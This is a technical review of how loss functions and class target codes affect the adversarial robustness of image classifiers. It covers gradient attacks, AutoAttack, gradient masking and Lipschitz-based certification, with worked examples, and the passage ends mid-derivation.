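# How the choice of loss function and target representation affects the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

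## What do the loss function and the class targets do, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. The target representation is the vector that stands for each class, and the loss function measures how far the network's output is from the vector for the picture's labelled class. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, so the target representation and the loss function together determine what training aims at.

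Someone who can compute how an image classifier's output depends on the pixels can often make it misclassify an image through changes too small for a person to see. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to classify correctly despite such changes. Since 2018, researchers have asked whether a different loss function or different class targets make a classifier harder to fool. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss with one-hot targets. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) describe this choice as nearly universal, and they found little evidence or theory to explain why it had become so common.

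### From pixels to a decision

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The layers of the network turn them into a short list of raw scores, the logits, with one logit per class in the usual design. Suppose a network for cats, dogs and ships receives a picture of a cat and produces the logits (2, 1, 0). The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

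pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so softmax gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is cat. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is always the class with the largest logit.

During training, the one-hot target for a cat is (1, 0, 0). Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the true class:

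cross-entropy = −log p(true class)

For this image it is −log 0.665, or 0.41. Squared error compares the output with the target entry by entry. Hui and Belkin leave softmax out and apply it to the logits themselves, averaging over the K classes:

squared error = (1/K) × Σᵢ (zᵢ − yᵢ)²

where y is the target vector. That gives (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67.

The two losses can be compared by the direction in which they move the network, but not by their size. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the cat logit grows relative to the others. If the logits grow tenfold to (20, 10, 0), the decision stays the same and cross-entropy drops to about 0.00005, but squared error rises to 153.7 because its minimum is at (1, 0, 0). Starting from (2, 1, 0), a training step on cross-entropy therefore raises the cat logit, whereas a step on squared error lowers it from 2 towards 1.

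Papers define squared error differently. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, trained one of their networks on the squared error of the softmax output. This error is only 0.06 for the cat picture, and it cannot exceed 0.67 with three classes.

The choice of loss function hardly affects accuracy on unaltered images. Hui and Belkin trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and reached 95.9% accuracy with squared error and 96.3% with cross-entropy. A vision transformer reached 99.3% with squared error and 99.2% with cross-entropy. If the loss has a large effect on robustness, ordinary test accuracy will not show it.

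### Codewords in place of one-hot targets

The number of entries in a target can differ from the number of classes. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a string of bits, called a codeword, and trained a learner to predict every bit. To classify a new case, they chose the class whose codeword was nearest to the predicted string. One example is a six-bit code for handwritten digits, in which each bit marks a feature such as a vertical line or a closed curve. The output 110001 matches no digit's codeword, but it differs by one bit from 110000, the codeword for 4, so the predicted digit is 4.

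The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair of codewords is at least d apart, the nearest-codeword rule still gives the right class after up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. A set of codewords that can correct errors this way is an error-correcting output code, or ECOC. One-hot targets are only 2 apart, so they correct no errors. Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code for ten digits has a minimum distance of 7 and corrects any three wrong bits. Dietterich and Bakiri add that errors in different positions must be fairly independent, since a code cannot correct many simultaneous errors, and this condition matters a good deal when an attacker is involved.

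Neural networks usually output real numbers instead of bits, and the rule then uses ordinary squared distance. Take four-entry codewords for the same three classes:

- cat: (1, −1, 1, −1)
- dog: (1, 1, −1, −1)
- ship: (1, −1, −1, 1)

A network that ends in tanh, which keeps each output between −1 and 1, might output (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, −0.7) for an image of a cat. The squared distance from this output is 0.90 to the cat codeword, 4.10 to dog and 4.50 to ship, so the classifier picks cat. The training loss for this image is also 0.90, or that value averaged over the four entries.

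These codewords come from a Hadamard matrix, so any two differ in exactly half their positions. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) applies Hadamard codewords to object detection and to labelling the regions of an image. Saito and Roy instead drew each codeword at random, as 128 numbers between −1 and 1.

### What the attacker may do

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum distance allowed between an adversarial example and the original image. Most work in this field uses the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The alternatives are the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 distance, which counts altered pixels.

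An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must predict a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. Papers usually report the classifier's accuracy under untargeted attacks and the attacker's success rate under targeted ones, so greater robustness means higher accuracy or a lower success rate.

What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including the weights and, for a coded network, the codewords. A transfer attack requires less knowledge because the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real one.

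### Four gradient attacks

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction, in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

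where x is the image, y its true class and L the loss. For a targeted attack the attacker subtracts instead, and uses the gradient of the loss towards the desired class, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the method's success to many small effects adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights of average size m, the attack shifts it by ε × m × n. With 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.02, the shift is about 1.9, more than the lead of 1 that cat had over dog. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence,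 then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per pixel value.

One big step can overshoot because a network is only roughly linear. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and clips the image back into the budget after each one. For a budget of 8/255, their rule gives ten steps of 1/255.

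Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends BIM by starting from a random point inside the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks, treats BIM as PGD without the random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values were nearly the same across runs. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work, including the AutoAttack results below, qualified this conjecture.

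FGSM, BIM and PGD all fix the budget and do as much damage as it allows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that succeeds. Their L2 attack finds the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f compares logits directly. For a target class t it is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with a floor at zero in the basic version. On the cat picture with target dog, f starts at 2 − 1 = 1 and reaches 0 when dog catches up. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and a binary search finds a good value for each image. Many later tables use the label "CW" for something else, namely PGD run on Carlini and Wagner's f within a fixed budget.

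### Datasets and usual budgets

Most experiments on losses and targets use four small datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing, and is harder to classify. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes.

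The usual L∞ budget, ε, is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, on both CIFAR sets. MNIST allows a larger budget because nearly all its pixels are black or white. The budget has a natural ceiling of 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than that can turn any image into uniform grey. Budgets in older papers vary widely. Saito and Roy tested CIFAR-10 at values from 0.01 to 0.4, so a reader has to check ε before comparing their results with others.

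### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The most dependable way to raise the latter has been adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that the trainer attacks afresh at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a worst case inside an average:

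minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The formula does not specify the loss L. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM images equal weight, which cut an MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, FGSM training does not protect against PGD. They trained on PGD examples instead, with seven steps per image on CIFAR-10.

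The resulting CIFAR-10 network shows how much robust accuracy depends on the attacker. All figures below come from Mądry and colleagues and are for that network at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Where the attacker got the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
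| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | the network itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |

The transfer attack in the last row, used alone, would have made the network look almost immune. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and the bound is loose when the attack is weak.

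### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers were testing their defences with attacks they had tuned themselves, and others repeatedly measured lower robust accuracy for the same defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) responded by introducing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from logit differences. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and runs a random search guided by the model's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

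Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack uses the same procedure for every model, so its results can be compared between papers, which was rarely possible with earlier results. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

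Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should be treated as one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, cannot be automated.

### The training loss and the attack loss

Goodfellow and colleagues defined FGSM with the same loss that trained the network, and many attack programs do the same. Once the weights are fixed, however, an attacker can maximize any function of the network's output, and the only test of that function is whether maximizing it leads to a wrong class.

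The choice of loss function strongly affects how well an attack works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack losses on the same MNIST networks, with random target classes. With projected descent, their logit-difference loss reached every target with an average L2 change of 3.41. The same difference computed on softmax outputs reached only 74% of targets. Cross-entropy reached every target but needed an average change of 4.11. Carlini and Wagner rank cross-entropy worst of the seven, which is harsh given that three of the others missed many targets.

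Croce and Hein found a similar gap on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy under their improved PGD was 54.00% when the attack used cross-entropy and 48.53% when it used their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image that is still correctly classified, DLR is minus the gap between the top two logits, divided by the gap between the first and the third. For the cat picture, DLR is −0.5 with logits of either (2, 1, 0) or (20, 10, 0), but the gradient of cross-entropy is several thousand times smaller in the second case, even though the network makes the same decisions.

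A new training loss can lower an attack's success rate in two ways. It may move the decision boundaries further from the images, or it may leave them as close as before but make the gradient of the attack's loss no longer lead towards them, which researchers call gradient masking. Robust accuracy measured with a single attack is not enough to determine which of these happened, and most disputes about losses and targets are about this question.

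Codewords make this problem worse because standard attacks expect one logit per class. Saito and Roy's attack software assumed cross-entropy, so they had to change it to increase the squared error between the output and the codeword. This is a reasonable first adaptation, but it can mislead because a higher squared error does not always mean a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues would call such a loss inconsistent. In the three-class example, all the codewords begin with 1. An attacker who moves the first output from 0.9 to −0.9 raises the squared error to the cat codeword from 0.90 to 4.50, but gets no closer to a misclassification because the squared errors to the dog and ship codewords grow by the same amount.

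Comparing distances removes the fault. The squared distance to dog exceeds the squared distance to cat by 3.20 both before and after that move, so an attacker who optimizes this difference has no reason to change the first output. Saito and Roy also built an attack that replaces the logits in Carlini and Wagner's f with distances to the codewords. Its loss reaches zero exactly when the network picks the target class.

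## Why might the loss or the class targets affect robustness at all?

If a classifier represents classes with codewords, an attacker has to push its output across the gap between codewords to change its answer. How hard this is depends on both the size of the gap and how fast the output moves when the pixels change, so widening the gap does not necessarily make the classifier more robust.

### A bound from separation and sensitivity

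Let f(x) be the network's output on image x, and let c be the true class's codeword. Suppose that any two codewords are at least D apart and that f(x) is within r of c. Suppose also that changing the image by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. All distances are L2.

An attacker now adds a change δ. The new output lies within r + L‖δ‖ of the right codeword. Every other codeword is at least D away from the right one, so the output is still at least D − r − L‖δ‖ from each of them. The right codeword remains the nearest if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

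‖δ‖ < (D/2 − r) / L

No change smaller than this alters the class. In the earlier example with four-entry codewords, D is 2.83 and the output for the cat picture is 0.95 from the cat codeword. The class is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for any change below 0.47 if L = 1, but only for changes below 0.047 if L = 10.

The actual distances give a slightly better figure. The decision switches from cat to dog on the plane halfway between the two codewords, and the output's distance to that plane is the difference of the two squared distances divided by 2D. For the cat picture that is (4.10 − 0.90)/5.66, or 0.57. With one-hot targets the same formula becomes the lead of the top logit over the runner-up, divided by √2. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known L, use it to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no attack can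 succeed:

certified radius = lead / (L√2)

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, for a total L2 distance of up to 1.74. Even a network that hit every one-hot target exactly would need an L of 0.41 or less for the bound to cover that budget. The bound gives only a minimum for the robust radius, because L describes the network's steepest point and the network may be much flatter around a particular image.

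### Spacing the codewords further apart

If every codeword and the weights of a linear last layer are multiplied by ten, D, r and L all grow tenfold and the bound does not change. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about logits. Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 that makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples.

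A large lead for the correct class is therefore no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot how an ordinary residual network's output changes around one CIFAR-10 image. The correct class leads by 10.2 at the image itself, but this lead falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

The table gives the distance between codewords divided by their length, so that the codes can be compared on one scale. The 15-bit code is Dietterich and Bakiri's, with −1 in place of 0, and the random codewords follow Saito and Roy's method. Simplex targets are equally spaced points on a sphere.

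| Targets for ten classes | Smallest distance | Length | Distance at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Hadamard, 16 entries of ±1 | 5.66 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 15-bit error-correcting code | 5.29 | 3.87 | 1.37 |
| Random, 128 entries (typical values) | 9.24 | 6.53 | 1.41 |
| Simplex | 1.49 | 1 | 1.49 |

The Hadamard codewords are four times as far apart as one-hot targets, but only because they are longer vectors. When all targets are scaled to length 1, the error-correcting code is slightly worse spaced than one-hot, and no other code could do much better than one-hot. For K vectors of length 1, the squared distances over all pairs add up to at most K², so the average squared distance is at most 2K/(K − 1). With ten classes, this caps the smallest distance at 1.49, which the simplex reaches, compared with 1.41 for one-hot targets.

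The distance between images also limits the guaranteed radius. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart, and the network maps each to within r of its codeword. The outputs are then at least D − 2r apart, so L must be at least (D − 2r)/d. Putting this into the bound gives a guaranteed radius of at most d/2, whatever the code, because spacing the codewords further apart forces the network to be steeper between the same two images.

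### Orthogonal and simplex targets are one-hot targets in disguise

For squared error, the equivalence extends beyond distances. Suppose the network ends in a linear layer, which outputs weighted sums of the last features plus constants called biases, and the loss adds up the squared errors over all entries. Hadamard codewords, like one-hot vectors, are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. If K orthogonal codewords all have length s, then codeword k equals sQeₖ, where eₖ is the one-hot vector of class k and Q is a matrix whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1.

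Any output splits into a part sQu, which lies among the combinations of codewords, and a remainder v at right angles to all of them. For an image of class y,

‖f(x) − c‖² = s² ‖u − e_y‖² + ‖v‖²

The remainder adds the same amount to the squared distance to every codeword, so it does not affect the decision, and the linear layer can set it to zero. The loss is then the ordinary one-hot squared error of u, multiplied by a constant. The best network for the codewords is thus the best one-hot network with its outputs rotated and rescaled. Its L and D are both s times larger, so sixteen-entry Hadamard codewords, for which s = 4, give no gain over one-hot targets.

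One-hot targets become simplex targets through a shift and a rescaling instead of a rotation. Subtracting the average of all K one-hot vectors from each of them and multiplying by √(K/(K − 1)) gives a simplex whose points have length 1. The biases can absorb the shift and the weights can absorb the rescaling, so the squared error changes only by a factor of K/(K − 1), or 1.11 for ten classes. The simplex's small advantage in the table also disappears, because it came from measuring length from a different origin.

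*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that under squared error, the ideal output f(x) for an image is the average of the codewords, weighted by the probability of each class. With one-hot targets, that average is the list of class probabilities. With simplex targets vₖ of length 1, the same probabilities can be recovered from the output, because the probability of class k is ((K − 1) f(x)·vₖ + 1)/K.

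### Where the codes can still differ

The derivation compares networks that minimise the loss, but two training runs may reach different minima. With codewords of length 4 instead of 1, the gradients in the layers before the last are 16 times larger, while the last layer, measured in rescaled units, changes as fast as before. So a learning rate that suits one code may be wrong for the other. Penalties on large weights in the earlier layers also count for a sixteenth as much relative to the loss.

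Hu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with two equivalent types of target, simplex and one-hot, using the same learning rate and batch size. The network reached 95.02% clean accuracy with simplex targets and 89.75% with one-hot targets, and the one-hot run had still not fitted its training images after 200 passes. On a ResNet-18, the accuracies were 95.04% and 94.95%. Differences in robustness credited to the choice of targets may likewise come from the training settings.

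A final activation such as tanh also breaks the equivalence, because it limits the outputs to a box, and rotating the box changes which outputs are allowed. Tanh is flat near its limits, with a slope of 0.19 at an output of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99, so small changes to the image hardly move an output that is near a codeword of ±1 entries. This does not move the decision boundary further away, because the output must still change from one codeword to the other somewhere between two images, and if it is flat at both ends it must be steeper in the middle. Saito and Roy combined tanh with random codewords, which are nearly orthogonal at 128 entries (the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.09). The theory gives no reason to expect a gain from the codewords themselves in such a code.

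The third possibility is to split the code over several networks. So far, every output entry has combined the same features, so a change that disturbs those features can disturb every entry at once. Suppose instead that 16 separate networks each compute one entry of a Hadamard codeword, each with Lipschitz constant ℓ. If all 16 are most sensitive to the same change in the image, the combined constant is 4ℓ, and the guaranteed radius for a perfect output is 0.71/ℓ. If their most sensitive directions are at right angles to each other, the combined constant is ℓ and the radius is 2.83/ℓ.

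This factor of four is the geometric form of Dietterich and Bakiri's condition that errors in different positions be fairly independent. Separate training does not ensure this independence. The transfer attack from a separately trained copy lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 23 points, so the two networks evidently shared many of their weak directions.

### Does cross-entropy leave the boundary too close?

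The loss function could matter even when the targets are fixed, because different losses have different minima. Cross-entropy, unlike squared error, keeps falling as a correct network's outputs grow. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives the two-class cross-entropy to zero on a set containing both classes, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the largest stretching factor (spectral norm) of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

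However, growth in L is harmless if the lead grows equally fast. For example, the classifier f(x) = λx can separate two training points at −1 and 1. Cross-entropy falls towards zero only as λ goes to infinity, but the boundary stays at 0, a distance of 1 from both points.

The same caution applies to an argument by Saito and Roy. They use the fact that an attack with budget ε raises the average loss by at most ε times the product of the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network. They report smaller Lipschitz bounds for squared error, but a smaller bound indicates greater robustness only if the correct class's lead over the other classes has not shrunk with it.

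Robustness depends on the margin, the distance from the training points to the decision boundary. For linear classifiers, theory supports cross-entropy. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights, but their direction converges to the solution of a maximum-margin problem. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, point out that this problem also penalises the bias b. The true maximum-margin boundary minimises ‖w‖², where w is the weight vector, subject to every training point scoring at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead, so it avoids large biases even when a large bias would give the best boundary.

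A two-point example shows how cross-entropy can reduce the margin. One class is at (11, 1) and the other at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line at 10, which has a margin of 1 and w = (1, 0) but needs a bias of −10. Cross-entropy tends to w = (1, −5) with a bias of −5, because the squared weights and bias then sum to 51 rather than 101. The points still score 1 and −1, but the margin falls to 1/√26, or 0.196, about a fifth of the best value. An attacker can cross this boundary by mostly changing the second coordinate, which is the same for both training points.

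Nar and colleagues prove the general version. If the training points share fixed values Δₖ along some set of perpendicular directions, then

margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + b² Σₖ Δₖ²)

where γ is the best possible margin and the scale is the one used above. The more directions in which the data do not vary, the more terms the sum has. But the formula also shows how fragile the effect is. Subtracting the mean (10, 1) from both points makes the best bias zero, and cross-entropy then finds the full margin of 1.

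The theorem is relevant to neural networks because their last layer is a linear classifier of the features below it, and those features often vary in few directions. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes, planes and horses. After training by gradient descent with momentum, its 84 features varied in only two directions. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalization, almost all the variation was in about 20 directions.

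Their remedy is differential training, which applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes. In the example the difference is (2, 0), so the constant second coordinate drops out. For linear classifiers, they prove that the method finds the best direction. On deep networks, a cross-entropy version did not produce a large margin in image space. The layers before the last can be so steep that a large margin between features corresponds to a tiny one between images. A squared-error version worked better, and Nar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent on squared error tends to reach solutions with a smaller L. They measured the improvement with library versions of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the result is only as reliable as those attacks.

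Nar and colleagues' case against cross-entropy is also weaker than their title suggests. They write that other well-known losses would probably fail too, because data that vary in few directions leave some parameters unconstrained under any of them. Pang and colleagues also link cross-entropy to adversarial examples, but through how densely it packs the features.

### The margin theorem for squared error

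By contrast, Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a network trained on squared error makes no mistakes and its decision boundary stays at least some fixed distance C > 0 from every possible image of either class. C does not depend on the number of training images.

The assumptions are strong. There are two classes, with a gap between them and targets of −1 and 1. The images lie on a sphere of radius 1, and neither class has regions where examples are vanishingly rare. The network has one hidden layer, so wide that training hardly changes any single weight and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Hu and colleagues also assume that the complexity of the trained network stays below a constant, and they note that a fixed limit on its Lipschitz constant would work instead.

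The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The proof shows that, with enough training images, the output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1/4 everywhere on the two classes. The output is 0 on the boundary. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, every point in either class is therefore at least 1/(4L) from the boundary. This is the basic bound again, with D = 2 and r = 3/4. Squared error explains why the outputs are close to their targets, but smoothness, which is hard to secure in practice, is a premise of the proof.

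The theorem gives no value for C, and no matching theorem shows that cross-entropy does worse under the same conditions. Converting C to an L∞ budget also means dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values, a factor of about 55 for CIFAR-10. (The paper's remark on this conversion has the factor upside down.) In Hu and colleagues' experiments with ordinary networks and training, AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero with either loss.

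### Fixing the Lipschitz constant by design

The arguments so far share a problem, which is that nobody controls L. Computing it exactly for an ordinary network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Multiplying the individual layers' constants gives an upper limit, but it is usually far too high to be useful.

Some researchers therefore build networks in which L cannot exceed a chosen value. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector, and the ReLU activation has a constant of 1. If every weight matrix is orthogonal and the activations are ReLUs, the whole network has L ≤ 1. A single evaluation of the network then gives a certified radius. With logits of (2, 1, 0), no change to the cat picture smaller than 0.71 could alter its predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that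 the network classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it never exceeds the true robust accuracy.

The guarantee depends on a correct L. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to compute the largest singular value, approaches that value from below. Stopping the method early therefore understates L and makes every certificate too large.

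In these networks the loss function has a clear effect, because scaling up the outputs is no longer an option. Béthune and colleagues study two-class cross-entropy with a temperature τ:

loss = −log σ(τ y f(x)), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a))

where y is 1 or −1 and the sign of f(x) decides the class. The size of f(x) is itself a certified radius when L = 1. In an unconstrained network, training could cancel τ by rescaling the last layer. Here it cannot, and τ determines which images the training concentrates on. Each image pulls on the network in proportion to σ(−τ y f(x)). Consider one image that is correct with a score of 0.5, and another that is wrong by 0.1. At τ = 1 their weights are 0.38 and 0.52, so training works on both. At τ = 100 the weights are practically 0 and 1, and training attends only to the mistake.

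Béthune and colleagues analyse the loss at both extremes of τ. As τ approaches 0, the loss approaches log 2 − τ y f(x)/2, so minimising it maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified examples. They prove that the resulting classifier's error rate can be arbitrarily close to one half, even for some pairs of classes that do not overlap. As τ grows, the minimiser approaches the highest accuracy on the training data, and the radii shrink. For values in between, the evidence is experimental. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, robustness fell and accuracy rose as τ increased.

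They also show that the constraint does not limit which decision boundaries a network can represent. One of their networks with L = 1 fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy. They attribute part of such networks' poor reputation to software that leaves τ at 1. With a tuned loss, a small network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

Allowing a larger L has the same effect on the loss as raising τ, so comparing networks with different limits on L also shows the effect of temperature. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a series of such networks on CIFAR-10 in *LiST*. The certified column uses an L2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), and the AutoAttack column uses an L2 budget of 0.5.

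| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| No limit, ordinary training | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |
| No limit, adversarial training | 87.0% | – | 61.9% |

From L = 4 upwards, robustness falls as clean accuracy rises. The network with L = 1 fits the data too poorly to be either accurate or robust. The table also shows how conservative certificates can be. At L = 128, they cover fewer than 1% of images, yet a third of the images withstand AutoAttack at a perturbation budget more than three times as large. Adversarial training does better against AutoAttack than any network in the series, but it provides no guarantee.

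Temperature has this effect only during training. Chiron and colleagues show that dividing a trained network's logits by a constant shrinks the lead and L by the same factor, so every certified radius stays the same.

Other losses control the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness more directly. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y f(x)), falls as an image's score y f(x) rises to m and stays at zero beyond that. For several classes, Brau and colleagues describe a cross-entropy that subtracts an offset from the true class's score, typically √2 times L times the budget. For a budget of 36/255 and L = 1, the offset is 0.2. In their version the temperature divides the scores, so a high value favours robustness. A newer loss reduces the influence of images that already exceed the required lead, which leaves more of the network's limited steepness for the others. When Chiron and colleagues raised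 the offset from 0 to 3 while adjusting L automatically, certified accuracy rose from 34.5% to 63.1% and clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the temperature in object detection, where it again trades accuracy against robustness.

The scale of the targets also matters when the Lipschitz constant L is fixed. With targets of ±s, the squared error is f(x)² − 2s y f(x) + s². When s is far larger than any output the network can reach, the middle term outweighs f(x)². Since s² is constant, training then maximises the average of y f(x), as cross-entropy does at a very low temperature. Widely spaced targets therefore favour large certified radii over accuracy. In an unconstrained network, the same change would only make the last layer's weights larger.

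## How can a new loss or target code stop an attack without making the classifier robust?

Many attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy, and this gradient shrinks as the gaps between logits grow. A training loss that produces large gaps can therefore raise measured robust accuracy without moving any decision boundary.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trace gradient masking to three causes: missing or numerically wrong gradients, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Numerical error is the main concern when only the loss or the targets change. Athalye and colleagues examined nine white-box defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

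### Where the gradient vanishes

An attack needs the gradient of its loss L with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this is

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ

The term ∇ₓzᵢ describes how logit i responds to the pixels, and it depends only on the network. The loss affects the gradient through the coefficients ∂L/∂zᵢ. If these are all zero, the attack has no direction to follow, even if the logits change steeply with the pixels.

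Cross-entropy with softmax equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z_y is the logit of the true class. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the softmax probability and yᵢ the one-hot target's entry for class i. For the cat picture with logits (2, 1, 0), the coefficients are (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), so an attack step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. All the coefficients approach zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1.

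For squared error on the softmax output, L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², the slope of softmax adds another factor:

∂L/∂zᵢ = 2pᵢ [(pᵢ − yᵢ) − Σₖ pₖ(pₖ − yₖ)]

The coefficients for the cat picture are (−0.240, 0.196, 0.044). They are close to zero whenever softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class, whether that class is right or wrong. When the wrong classes have a small total probability q, these coefficients are of order q², so they shrink faster than the cross-entropy coefficients, which are of order q.

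A coded network that ends in tanh has outputs oₖ = tanh(aₖ), where aₖ is the value before tanh. With codeword entries cₖ and L = Σₖ (oₖ − cₖ)², the gradient is

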